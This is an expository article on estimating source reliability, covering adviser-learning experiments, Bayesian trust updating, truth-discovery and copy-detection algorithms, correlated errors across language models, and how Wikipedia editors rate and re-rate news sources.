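People seem to learn about advisers in roughly this way. An early experiment by Behrens and colleagues (2008) combined advice with a reward task. *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* (2013) describes a version of the task with 290 trials. Participants chose between a blue and a green rectangle, and had to work out from recent results which was more likely to be rewarded. The odds sometimes reversed. In the original experiment, a computer generated the advice, but participants believed it came from another person. Behrens and colleagues concluded that people can learn about an adviser through the same associative processes they use to learn about rewards.

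In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (2014), Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues replaced the computer with a real adviser who sometimes had a reason to mislead. They paired 32 male volunteers as 16 players and 16 advisers. On each of 192 trials, the player bet on blue or green after seeing a pie chart with the true odds, which ranged from 55:45 to 75:25. The adviser received a tip about the outcome that was right 80% of the time, then held up a blue or green card. The player earned a bonus for finishing with more than 65 points and a bigger one for more than 115. The adviser earned the most if the player finished with between 35 and 50 points, and a smaller bonus for between 95 and 110. So the adviser had reason to help at first, to mislead once the player reached 35 points, and to help again if the player got past 50 anyway. Players knew that the adviser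 had his own incentives and that these might change, but not what they were.

The researchers fitted 12 models to the players' choices. The best was a three-level model in which players also followed their own beliefs less closely when the adviser's intentions seemed unstable. Its probability was 0.78, compared with less than 0.02 for the Rescorla–Wagner model that used both the advice and the pie chart. Nine advisers changed strategy when their incentives changed, and they gave correct advice 74% of the time. Four aimed to help throughout and were right 85% of the time. Three tried to confuse the player from the start and were right 56% of the time, and the players matched with them came to rely almost entirely on the pie chart.

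In a control task, the adviser wore a blindfold and drew cards from decks that were right either 80% or 20% of the time. A three-level model again explained the choices best, so people also track volatility when nobody intends to deceive them. But participants gave the advice less weight, and 64% of their bets were correct, compared with 73% in the main task. *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition* (2026) recorded the brain activity of 43 volunteers while an adviser alternated between stable and volatile phases. Signals related to errors in the advice came earlier than signals related to volatility, as the hierarchical model predicts.

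This is good evidence that tracking volatility is feasible, at least for young men playing a game in which they learn the true outcome immediately after every trial. Newspaper readers seldom get that feedback. A newspaper that changes hands once in twenty years also provides almost no data on how often it changes. A system could instead estimate the rate from several hundred local newspapers together, then use that rate for each newspaper until its own record supports a different one.

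### Judging a source by whether its claims seem plausible

Most claims can't be checked, so designers look for substitutes. *Distilling Information Reliability and Source Trustworthiness from Digital Traces* (Tabibian, Valera and colleagues, 2016) uses the time that statements survive on Wikipedia. In its model, the chance that an editor removes a statement at a given moment is the sum of one term for how unsettled the article is at that moment and another that depends on the cited source and the article's topics. A newspaper therefore loses little credit when editors delete its claims from an article they are rewriting every hour. The researchers fitted the model to about 19 million additions and removals in about 100,000 articles. They let each article's reliability vary over time but gave each source a fixed level of trust on each topic. If a newspaper's reliability changed after it was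 sold halfway through the data, the model would average the periods before and after the sale. Removals also reflect editors' opinions, which may be wrong.

Another substitute is checking whether a source's claims fit what the listener already believes. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) built a model in which a listener uses each report to revise both belief in the claim and trust in the source. In their model, a source is either perfectly reliable or reports at random.

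A slightly more realistic case has a source that is either 90% accurate or a coin-flipper, with an equal chance of each. The listener gives a claim, H, a probability of 0.2, and the source asserts it. This could have happened in four ways:

- H is true and the source is accurate: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09
- H is true and the source is a coin-flipper: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05
- H is false and the source is accurate: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04
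- H is false and the source is a coin-flipper: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20

The total is 0.38. H is true in 0.14 of this, so the listener's belief in H rises from 0.2 to 0.14/0.38, or 0.37. The source is accurate in 0.13 of it, so trust in the source falls from 0.5 to 0.13/0.38, or 0.34. Both changes are correct given what the listener knows, because an unlikely claim is more likely to come from a coin-flipper than from an accurate source.

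When the listener's beliefs are wrong, true claims can lower the listener's trust in the source and make the listener harder to correct. Suppose that H was true, and that the source then makes two more true claims, on separate matters, that the listener also considers only 20% likely. Trust falls to 0.21 and then to 0.12. The first claim raised the listener's belief from 0.2 to 0.37, but the third raises it only to 0.26.

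An AI system with outdated training could easily make this mistake. A model whose training data on Vietnam predates July 2025 would assign a low probability to the country having 34 provinces. If it judged sources by plausibility, it would lower its trust in the newspapers that had updated their figures and raise its trust in those that had not. A captured source can also exploit the method by printing falsehoods that its audience expects. If a listener considers each of three false claims 80% likely, trust in the source that makes them rises from 0.5 to 0.76.

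People judge sources by their claims. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 131 participants to rate the reliability of various people from 0 to 10, before and after reading a claim from each. For example, a clinical nurse specialist recommended either plenty to drink (expected) or valium (unexpected) for a severe cough. Expected claims raised ratings by an average of 0.45 points, and unexpected claims lowered them by 1.12. In a repeat with 79 new participants, expected claims again raised ratings, by 0.51 points, but unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.2, which could have been due to chance.

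The same researchers also found that participants believed a claim less after hearing it from an unreliable person, such as a drug addict giving medical advice. This fits a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, who was one of the experimenters. In his model, reliability can take any value from 0 to 1, and a source below 0.5 is "anti-reliable", so its claims count as evidence for the opposite. The finding does not fit Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which a source is at worst uninformative. However, an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch supported Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their trust, so it is still unclear which model describes people better.

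Entrenchment gets worse when sources can be anti-reliable, because a listener can then treat contrary evidence as support. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) simulated networks of 50 agents trying to decide whether a hypothesis was true, which it always was. The agents received occasional evidence from the world and reports from their neighbours. Some agents revised their trust using Olsson's model, and others kept it fixed at about two-thirds. Over 50 rounds, the agents that revised their trust got closer to the truth at first, but when the evidence was right only 66% of the time, the fixed-trust agents later overtook them. In some runs, the agents that revised their trust split into two stable camps, although none had any motive to favour one side. Each camp treated the other's reports as evidence for its own view.

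Revising trust brought little benefit to isolated agents in earlier simulations that von Sydow and colleagues report. Each agent received ten pieces of evidence. Agents that revised their trust were about as accurate as those that did not, and slightly less accurate when the source was highly reliable. When the source was usually wrong, neither kind of agent discovered this, although Olsson's model can represent such a source. An agent that starts out trusting a consistent liar comes to believe the lies, which makes the liar's next claims seem plausible. Revising trust did help somewhat when the agents began with accurate background knowledge. This suggests that judging sources by the plausibility of their claims is most useful to an AI system on subjects it already knows well, where it needs sources least.

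Groups can move apart even if nobody treats a source as anti-reliable. In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter (2021) argue that different starting views of the sources' reliability can be enough. Suppose a newspaper says that the water is safe and a laboratory says that it is not. One reader considers the newspaper 90% reliable and the laboratory 60%, and another reader thinks the reverse. If both begin 50% confident that the water is safe, the first ends up at 86% and the second at 14%, although they have read the same two reports.

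### What independent checks repair

A check helps because its result does not depend on what the listener already believed. The table uses the earlier example of a source that is either 90% accurate or flipping a coin, with trust starting at 0.5, and compares the two ways of judging the source after three reports.

| The three reports | Trust judged by plausibility | Trust after checks |
|---|---|---|
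| True, but the listener thought each 20% likely | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| False, but the listener thought each 80% likely | 0.76 | 0.01 |

Judging by plausibility reverses the correct order in these cases, and checks restore it. The cases are extreme, since all three of the listener's expectations are wrong, but this is when a listener most needs a good source.

A system can benefit fully from a check only if it remembers how the original report changed its beliefs. If the listener from the worked example later learns that H is true, only the first two of the four possibilities remain, and trust should rise from 0.34 to 0.09/0.14, or 0.64. A system that stored only the two results, 0.37 for the claim and 0.34 for the source, would correct its belief in H but leave the source's rating at 0.34. A log of which claims raised or lowered each rating would let it undo the penalty.

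von Sydow and colleagues point out that scoring a source against outcomes assumes that the outcomes are certain, which strictly speaking they never are. An imperfect checker is still nearly as good as a perfect one in this example. If the checker is right 95% of the time, and marks the three true reports as true and the three false ones as false, trust ends at 0.84 and 0.02 instead of 0.85 and 0.01.

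It matters more that the checker's errors are independent of the source and of the system. People's experience of following advice may not meet this condition. *The Neural Basis of Following Advice* (Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues, 2011) found that a single piece of advice, given before a learning task began, had a lasting influence on what people learned. The best explanation was that they judged outcomes more favourably when they came from the recommended option. Users who rate an AI system's answers may likewise favour a newspaper they already like, and a reliability score that learns from their ratings would then include that bias.

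## Mathematical models of sources that copy one another

Most claims go unchecked, so people and AI systems often judge them by how many sources agree. This works well if the sources got their information independently. Suppose five websites each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and all five report that a bridge will close tomorrow. If the reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 4, so a reader who starts at even odds ends at 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If four of the sites copied the first, their agreement adds nothing, and the odds are 4 to 1.

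False news stories can spread when sources copy one another. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and false reports of a second United Airlines bankruptcy.

### Partial copying

Many sites copy some of their reports and research the rest. Suppose a second site copies the first with probability 0.5, and its own reporting is right 80% of the time. The first site has reported that the bridge will close. If this is true, the chance that the second site reports it too is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9. If it is false, the chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. The second report therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, instead of the 4 that an independent report would give. Four such sites and the first together give odds of about 20 to 1. Even a site that copies 10% of the time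 multiplies the odds by only 2.9.

If the second site contradicts the first, however, it can't have copied that report, so its contradiction divides the odds by 4, as an independent site's would. A system that gave less weight to every report from sites that sometimes copy would underrate their disagreements, which are their most informative reports.

### Truth discovery

Truth discovery is a family of algorithms that estimate which claims are true and which sources are reliable at the same time, usually without any checked answers. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe a procedure that most of them share:

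1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, add up the weights of the sources behind each answer, and treat the answer with the highest total as true.
3. Give each source a new weight based on how often its answers match these winners.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Suppose three sites give dates for 20 lighthouses. Two of them nearly always agree and the third often differs. For the last lighthouse, one of the agreeing sites has no entry and the other two sites give different dates. A simple vote is tied, but the loop picks the date from the site that usually matched the winning dates.

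The loop can work without checked answers because a question often has one true answer and many false ones. Suppose there are ten possible wrong answers, and two independent sites are each right 80% of the time. Both give the true answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). They give the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time, because both have to be wrong (0.2 × 0.2) and also give the same one of the ten wrong answers (÷ 10). So when they agree, they are 160 times as likely to be right as wrong.

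Copying undermines this reasoning. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example of five sites that list the employers of five database researchers. Site 1 is right about all five. Sites 4 and 5 copied Site 3 with some changes, and the three sites outvote the others with a wrong answer for three researchers. The table shows how often each site matches the winners of a simple majority vote, and the accuracy that an algorithm with copy detection eventually assigns to it.

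| Site | Actual accuracy | Match with majority vote | Estimate with copy detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 40% | 97% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 61% |
| 3 (copied) | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 4 (copier) | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 5 (copier) | 20% | 80% | 21% |

Without copy detection, the next round would give Sites 3, 4 and 5 even more weight, so the loop would select the same wrong answers in that round and every later one.

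Li and colleagues also warn that starting with equal weights makes the results depend on the majority. In one task they cite, 62% of the true answers came from only one or two of the 18 systems. Even a small set of checked answers can improve the results.

### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied truth discovery to a large part of the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion statements from more than 2 billion pages. Each statement had a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". By default, the model started with an accuracy of 80% for every source, then alternated between estimating the facts and estimating the sources' accuracy. The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the pages did, so the model also estimated whether each page really contained the statement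 extracted from it. Otherwise, a site's estimated accuracy could fall because a program had misread it.

The team scored 119 million pages for accuracy, and the scores had little to do with popularity. Of 15 gossip websites, 14 were in the top 15% on PageRank, which measures popularity by the links between pages, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The team also examined 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

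Basing the initial estimate of each source's accuracy on Freebase, a public database of facts, reduced the average squared error of the model's probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied part of the answer key, so this result may overstate the benefit.

Knowledge-Based Trust treats sources as independent and describes copy detection across billions of pages as an open problem. The statements it used also came from a single collection in July 2014, so its scores can't show whether a site is becoming more or less reliable.

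### Detecting copiers by their errors

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. The table applies their formulas to two sites that are each right 80% of the time on questions with ten possible wrong answers. It compares the case where the sites are independent with the case where one copies 80% of its answers from the other.

| Result on one question | If independent | If one copies | Factor in favour of copying |
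|---|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |
| Different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

Suppose the odds that one of two sites copies the other start at 1 to 4, and the sites then agree on 13 of 15 questions. If all 13 shared answers are true, the odds fall to about 1 to 9. If three of them are false, the odds rise to about 4,000 to 1.

This test requires knowing which answers are false, which in turn requires knowing which sources copied. The algorithm therefore estimates both repeatedly, as in truth discovery. In the example of the five sites, it first puts the probability of copying between Sites 1 and 2 at 87%, because they share three answers. After it discounts the votes of the other three sites, it classifies those shared answers as true, and the probability falls to 18%. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava stress that copy detection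 has to begin in the first round, because otherwise a widely copied error already counts as true by the time detection starts.

The algorithm multiplies each site's vote by the estimated probability that the site did not copy the answer. This weighting is an approximation. For the site that copies half its reports, a half-weight vote multiplies the odds by 2, but the correct factor is 1.5.

The researchers tested their methods on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 computer science books, and compared the results for 100 books with the names on the covers. A majority vote got 71 right. Weighting shops by estimated accuracy raised this to 79, detecting copying instead raised it to 83, and doing both raised it to 87. A vote among only the ten most-copied bookshops got 58% right, so being widely copied is not good evidence that a source is reliable. In simulations with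 many copiers, weighting by accuracy without detecting copying did worse than a simple vote.

Copy detection stops crude manipulation better than subtle manipulation. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sites, even 1,000 sites that copied everything from one false source could not get a single false answer accepted. But six false sites were enough if they copied only half their entries and picked the rest at random. Four were enough when the original false source was wrong only about that answer and the others copied 80% of their entries. Changing five answers at once took more than 700 such sites. The owner of the chemical works could try something similar with a few newspapers that lie only about the water.

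### Copying from a good source

Li and colleagues point out that looking for shared mistakes does not work well when sites copy a good source. If both sites are 95% accurate, a shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.04.

This copying does little harm while the source stays reliable, but it becomes dangerous if the source becomes unreliable. Suppose five newspapers have reprinted an honest news agency for years, and a government then captures the agency. The newspapers have few shared errors on record, so a system may still treat them as independent when they all print the agency's first false report. The five matching reports then look like strong confirmation. If a later check shows that the report is false, that one shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 160. Agency credits and links can reveal the connection earlier, so a system should record them while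 the agency is still reliable.

### Using dates to find copiers

Dates can reveal copying even when the copied claims are true. *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) looks at which site updates each entry first and which sites follow. A site that always follows another may just be slow, so the method also estimates how many real changes each site records, how quickly it records them and how often it makes mistakes.

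Suppose a restaurant guide records 40% of closures, and 40% of those within a week. On its own, it has a 16% chance of recording a given closure within a week. If it copies 80% of the updates on another site that already lists the closure, the chance is about 83%, so a match is about five times as likely if the guide is copying. For a guide that records 90% of closures, and 90% of those within a week, the chances are 81% and 96%, so a match is only weak evidence of copying. Updates that are already out of date when a site makes them are stronger evidence, especially if another site made the same ones earlier.

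The method allows copying to start and stop. On each date, either two sites are independent or one is a copier of the other, though a copier may not be copying on that date. The model assumes that copiers usually remain copiers, so one coincidence has a limited effect. This would suit a newspaper that fires its reporters and starts reprinting a rival, since its earlier reports could still count as independent. In simulations with 20 observation dates, the estimated date of the switch was off by an average of 0.44 dates for independent sites that became copiers, and by 2 dates for copiers that became independent.

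The researchers also collected Manhattan restaurant listings from 12 websites once a week for eight weeks in early 2009. The sites removed 467 restaurants from their lists, and phone calls showed that 280 of these had closed. Of the closures the method identified, 86% were real, and it found 87% of all real closures. Without copy detection, the figures were 83% and 88%, so detecting copying made little difference here. The method found copying in 12 of the 66 pairs of sites, but the researchers had only indirect evidence that this was correct. For example, one suspected copier had added restaurants after they closed.

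Many web pages have no reliable dates, and a system that visits a site once a month can miss which site published first. When a simulated detector had only the latest entries, it scored 0.25 out of 1 on a measure that combines false alarms and missed copiers. Copy detection can also make truth discovery 10 to 100 times slower, according to *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015).

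Two newspapers that do not copy each other may still take unemployment figures from the same statistics office. A system should count them as one source for those figures but as two for their own reporting on a strike, so it needs to estimate dependence separately for each topic.

### Paraphrases and AI-written text

These algorithms compare entries such as names and dates, but most news is ordinary prose. Tabibian and colleagues note that earlier methods typically need structured facts or assume that each question has a settled answer. A rewritten article can repeat another article's claims without sharing any of its sentences, so a system has to identify the claims before comparing them.

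Language models can help identify sources that copy one another. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) trace cited pages back to "evidence roots", counting reposts and paraphrases of the same material as one root. They examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had already passed a correctness test. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several pages that did not provide independent support.

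The team then trained a small model to judge how answers use evidence, and used its scores to train another model that writes answers. Among answers that cited several supporting pages, the share that failed the test of independence fell from 43% before this training to 35% afterwards. Most of the overall improvement came from answers that had previously lacked a relevant citation.

AI models can also make the same mistake without copying each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026)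 reports a higher figure of 87% for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

A shared error is weaker evidence of copying when independent sources often make the same errors. In the earlier table, independent errors match 10% of the time, and a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by 40. If they match 60% of the time, the factor is about 7, and at 87% it is about 5. A detector that ignored this could wrongly conclude that one AI-written site had copied another, though it would still be right to discount their agreement.

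Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both error rates are 20% and the correlation is 0.5, the models both accept a false claim 12% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The 12% rate is the same as for the site that copies half its reports. If the models' errors on true claims are equally correlated, the second model's agreement also multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.5.

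Using models from different families may not help much. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' internal states one way, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they used another way, the rate of shared errors rose slightly. They also cite Kohli (2026), who found that nine leading AI judges together provide about as much information as two independent votes.

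Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that finds some shared errors without using an answer key or assuming that models are independent. The test presents two models with a pair of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models label both claims true, they must share an error. But if both label only the false claim true, the test detects no error, so it gives only the minimum number of errors the models share.

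## How Wikipedia's editors judge and re-judge sources

English Wikipedia's volunteer editors rate a newspaper or website by debating its reliability in public, without using a formula. They record their conclusion and link it to the debate. Since 2018 they have collected these conclusions in the perennial sources list, a table of sources whose reliability people keep disputing. An AI system could use these ratings directly, and its designers can also learn from how well editors keep them up to date.

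### From a dispute to a rating

In a typical dispute, one editor cites a website in an article, another removes the citation, and one of them asks about it on a public page, the reliable sources noticeboard. Under the instructions on Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Noticeboard*, editors should check the archives first, then name the source, the article that uses it and any earlier discussions. The article matters because editors on the noticeboard consider whether a source is reliable in context.

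If the dispute is large or recurs, an editor can open a request for comment, a formal discussion of a set question. Uninvolved editors close it with a statement of what the participants agreed on. They are supposed to weigh arguments instead of counting votes, so three people who document a newspaper's errors should outweigh twenty who dislike it.

The outcome then goes on a list called *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. According to the list's page, a source generally qualifies after one request for comment or two significant discussions. A discussion needs only two editors to count as significant if its heading names the source, so in principle two people can put a website on the list by discussing it twice. Each entry gives a rating, links to the discussions, the year of the latest one and a short summary. Anyone can edit an entry, but only to summarise what the discussions concluded.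 A newer request for comment can overturn an older one.

| Rating | Meaning | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Right in most cases within its areas of expertise | Normal use, though editors still decide how much weight to give it |
| No consensus, or additional considerations apply | Editors disagree, or trust it only in some circumstances | Case by case |
| Generally unreliable | Questionable in most cases, for example because it does not correct errors | Normally none, and never for claims about living people |
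| Deprecated | Generally unreliable, and a request for comment decided to prohibit it | Almost none, apart from uncontroversial statements about itself |
| Blacklisted | Persistent abuse, usually by people spamming links | None, because the software blocks links unless editors approve a specific one |

Wikipedia blacklists sites mainly to deal with spam, so a blacklisted site isn't necessarily less accurate than a deprecated one. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, a bot usually removes links to a deprecated source if an unregistered or very new editor added them. More established editors see a warning that they can dismiss.

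The ratings are too coarse to serve as weights. Editors never estimate how often a source is right, so a newspaper that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 85% of the time could both be rated "generally reliable". But a report from the first should get over three times the weight of a report from the second. To get numerical weights, a system would have to check a sample of claims from each newspaper.

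### Ratings for topics and periods

The list can give one source several ratings. Editors reached no consensus on whether the general reporting of Anadolu Agency, Turkey's state-run news agency, is reliable, but they rated the agency generally unreliable on international politics and other controversial topics. An AI system could use the agency for a football result and look elsewhere for a report on a border clash.

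Ratings can also begin on a particular date. Editors deprecated the Russian news site Lenta.ru only for articles published since March 12, 2014, the day its owner dismissed the chief editor, and they have no consensus on its earlier articles. They later divided the record of the technology site CNET into three periods. Under a general rule in the perennial sources list, if a rating changes because the source itself changed, the new rating does not apply to what the source published before the change.

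This rule does for documents roughly what change-point detection does for scores. A retrieval system that follows it has to look up the source's rating for the date the article was published, not the date the user asks. A Lenta.ru report from 2012 should not lose weight because of what happened in 2014. The rule also covers sources that improve. When editors discussed the Hong Kong newspaper *Apple Daily* in 2020, they found it often reliable, but some were concerned that it had been less reliable in the past.

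Some entries cover republished reporting. Editors treat an Associated Press report as generally reliable even when another outlet republishes it, because the rating applies to the agency. They deprecated News Break, which republishes snippets of other outlets' articles, in favour of the original sources. Rating the original source avoids crediting or blaming a website for another outlet's reporting, but it doesn't show how many independent reports support a claim.

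The links to old discussions help editors find mistakes that the ratings alone would not show, such as a source that was rated without being explicitly discussed. In 2019, a request for comment deprecated a batch of sources associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, and editors took the broadcaster 112 Ukraine to be one of them. The following year, somebody pointed out that the participants had never explicitly discussed it. According to the list's entry, editors then rated 112 Ukraine generally unreliable but did not agree to deprecate it, and they reversed its blacklisting.

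### The *Daily Mail* decision

The *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid with one of the world's most popular news websites, was the first source that editors deprecated. They had been arguing about it since at least early 2015. In January 2017, one editor opened a request for comment on prohibiting its use except where an article demonstrably needed it. The discussion lasted about a month, according to Nieman Lab, a website about journalism. Mayhew (2017) reports in *Wikipedia ban condemned by Daily Mail* that 58 of 84 editors were in favour. On February 8, those who closed the discussion declared the paper generally unreliable and its use generally prohibited.

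Supporters linked to examples of false stories, including invented quotes and doctored pictures. *What's the Truth, What's the Use?*, a blog post about the decision on The Wikipedian, quotes one supporter who opposed using the *Mail* even for sports scores. This editor argued that other outlets would also report anything that really happened, so an event reported only by the *Mail* probably hadn't happened.

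The argument that Wikipedia would lose little by avoiding the paper is fairly strong for an encyclopedia, but it fails when a poor source has a scoop. The Wikipedian recalls that the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, reported the presidential candidate John Edwards's affair before anyone else had confirmed it. Wikipedia could wait for confirmation, but an AI system answering a question about today's news might have to mention the report and explain that it came from a single, unreliable source.

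Opponents of the ban argued that the Daily Mail was reliable on some subjects, that it might have been more reliable in the past, and that many equally bad sources remained in use, according to Slate's *Wikipedia's Daily Mail Ban Is a Welcome Rebuke to Terrible Journalism* (2017). The closers replied that other bad sources were outside the scope of the discussion, according to BetaNews' *Wikipedia bans use of Daily Mail as a source*. They accepted that the point about the paper's past was reasonable, but expected it to come up very rarely and told editors to use common sense.

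So editors did not specify when the *Mail* had become unreliable. For Lenta.ru, they could use the date of a dismissal, but a newspaper that declines slowly has no such date. Anyone who wants to cite a 1965 *Mail* report has to argue for it individually, which is workable for a few citations a year. An AI system that handles thousands of old articles would need an explicit estimate of how the paper's accuracy changed, which the decision does not provide.

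The newspaper replied that it and its website had published more than half a million stories in the previous year. Britain's press regulator had upheld only two accuracy complaints against each. The newspaper also accused the editors of political motives.

Neither side had measured the *Mail*'s accuracy. Even if only 0.1% of half a million stories a year were false, critics could find 500 examples. The regulator's count doesn't measure accuracy either, because most errors never lead to a formal ruling. Checking 200 randomly chosen stories from the *Mail* and 200 from a rival would have been much more informative than either argument. The examples themselves may also need checking, because Mayhew quotes the editor who opened the discussion as regretting, perhaps jokingly, the "flagrant misrepresentation of sources" in the proposal.

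Editors challenged the decision in a second request for comment over the winter of 2018–19 and upheld it, but they still disagreed about what it required. In a November 2019 thread in Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 280* (2019), one editor complained that people kept using the word "deprecated" without agreeing on what it meant or what to do about it. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, editors should review each old citation rather than remove them indiscriminately. The Outline, an online magazine, reported at the time of the first decision that Wikipedia had about 10,000 links to the *Mail* and that editors might never finish replacing them.

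An AI system faces the same backlog when it lowers a source's rating, because it may already have stored summaries and facts that relied on that source.

### Do the ratings change what editors cite?

Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, collected the history of 4.2 million citations to sources on the list. For deprecated and blacklisted sources, they compared how long citations lasted in the year before the rating and in the year after it. The median fell from 146 days to 45. The time by which three quarters of the citations had been removed fell proportionally less, from 248 days to 176.

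The researchers left the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun*, another British tabloid, out of the main analysis because editors had discussed their status several times, so the result is weak evidence about the most disputed cases. The analysis also measures a citation's lifespan from when it was added to when it was removed, which excludes citations that nobody removed. And a request for comment draws attention to a source, which could make editors remove its citations faster whatever rating they gave it.

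Another comparison in the study gives better evidence that the ratings themselves mattered. The share of articles citing at least one of 54 domains that editors later deprecated or blacklisted fell from 0.95% before the list existed to 0.17% by March 2022. Over the same period, the share citing any of 791 sites on an outside list of false or misleading news sources stayed at 0.65%. If editors had become more careful about bad sources in general, that share should have fallen too.

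The list probably does not explain all of the decline in citations to deprecated or blacklisted sources. In a random sample of 20,000 articles, the proportion of such citations began to fall in 2018, the year the list appeared, but in the 10,000 most-viewed articles, it began to fall in 2016.

These figures show that editors act on the ratings, but they don't test whether the ratings are right, because Baigutanova and colleagues used the list itself to define a risky source. If editors deprecated an accurate newspaper by mistake, its citations would disappear just as quickly, and the study would count this as an improvement.

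### Predicting ratings from editing

Editors also show what they think of a source by how they treat citations to it. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to predict a source's rating from 52 measures of this behaviour, such as how long its citations last and whether registered editors remove them. The model doesn't use the text, so it works in any language. The paper tests it on articles about climate change, COVID-19, biology, history and media, treating the ratings on the English list as correct.

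The model scored about 0.80 (where 1 is perfect) for the English edition and others with many active editors, and 0.65 for medium-sized editions. Results for the smallest editions varied widely. In English articles on climate change, the model identified 83% of the unreliable sources.

Some of this success is circular, because the list is one reason editors remove citations. When the researchers used only English edits from before the list existed, the model did notably worse, though it still picked up a useful signal. That weaker result better indicates how well editing behaviour could identify bad sources that nobody has rated.

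The model classified ResearchGate, a site where academics share papers, as reliable, although the list rates it unreliable. The researchers suggest that editors were using the site to link to free copies of journal articles. The model also gave Science-Based Medicine, a website that the list then considered generally reliable, only a 20% chance of being reliable in biology articles. Editors opened a new request for comment on that site in 2025. By June of that year, the perennial sources list had it in the middle category, though its summary still called it generally reliable and added that it was not peer-reviewed.

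This is only one case, but it suggests that a rise in removals could prompt editors to re-examine a source. To be useful for this, the model would need to be based mainly on recent edits, whereas D'Ignazi and colleagues averaged over each source's whole history.

### Differences between languages

The English ratings apply only to English Wikipedia. Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues found that 12 of more than 300 language editions had a perennial sources list in May 2023 (*A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia*, 2023). Editors were actively maintaining only six of those lists. The table compares the four lists that had enough explicit ratings to analyse.

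| Edition | Domains listed | Also on the English list | Articles citing a source on the edition's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,156 | 100% | 22.9% |
| Chinese | 211 | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| Russian | 60 | 15.0% | 5.7% |
| Swedish | 51 | 54.9% | 0.8% |

Sources that English editors reject remain common in other language editions. The *Daily Mail* appeared in 181 editions. Lenta.ru was frequent in Russian and Armenian articles, and the state-aligned tabloid site huanqiu.com in Chinese ones. Some editors may disagree with the English judgments or lack better sources on local subjects. In other cases, nobody may have judged the source. Among Uzbek articles that cited a deprecated or blacklisted source, 73% had started as translations, and the translators may have copied the citation from the original.

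A multilingual AI system trained on all these editions would therefore encounter the same source treated differently. If a source is cited in 181 languages, the system should not count each one as a separate endorsement.

### Ratings that nobody revisits

Editors reconsider a source when somebody complains about it. The list has no schedule for checking ownership, staff or accuracy, so reassessment can be slow. Editors deprecated Lenta.ru on December 21, 2019, more than five years and nine months after the site's change of editor. Individual Wikipedia editors may have stopped using the site much earlier, but anyone relying on the list would have had no warning before it was deprecated.

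Getting a rating changed is also difficult. Wikipedia's new page patrol source guide, which advises editors who review new articles, says challenges to sources on the perennial sources list are much less likely to succeed than challenges to a rating based on one discussion. The list itself warns that repeatedly reopening a recent, strong consensus may count as disruptive. These rules stop a determined group from constantly demanding a new verdict, but they also make the ratings behave like a score that gives old evidence a lot of weight.

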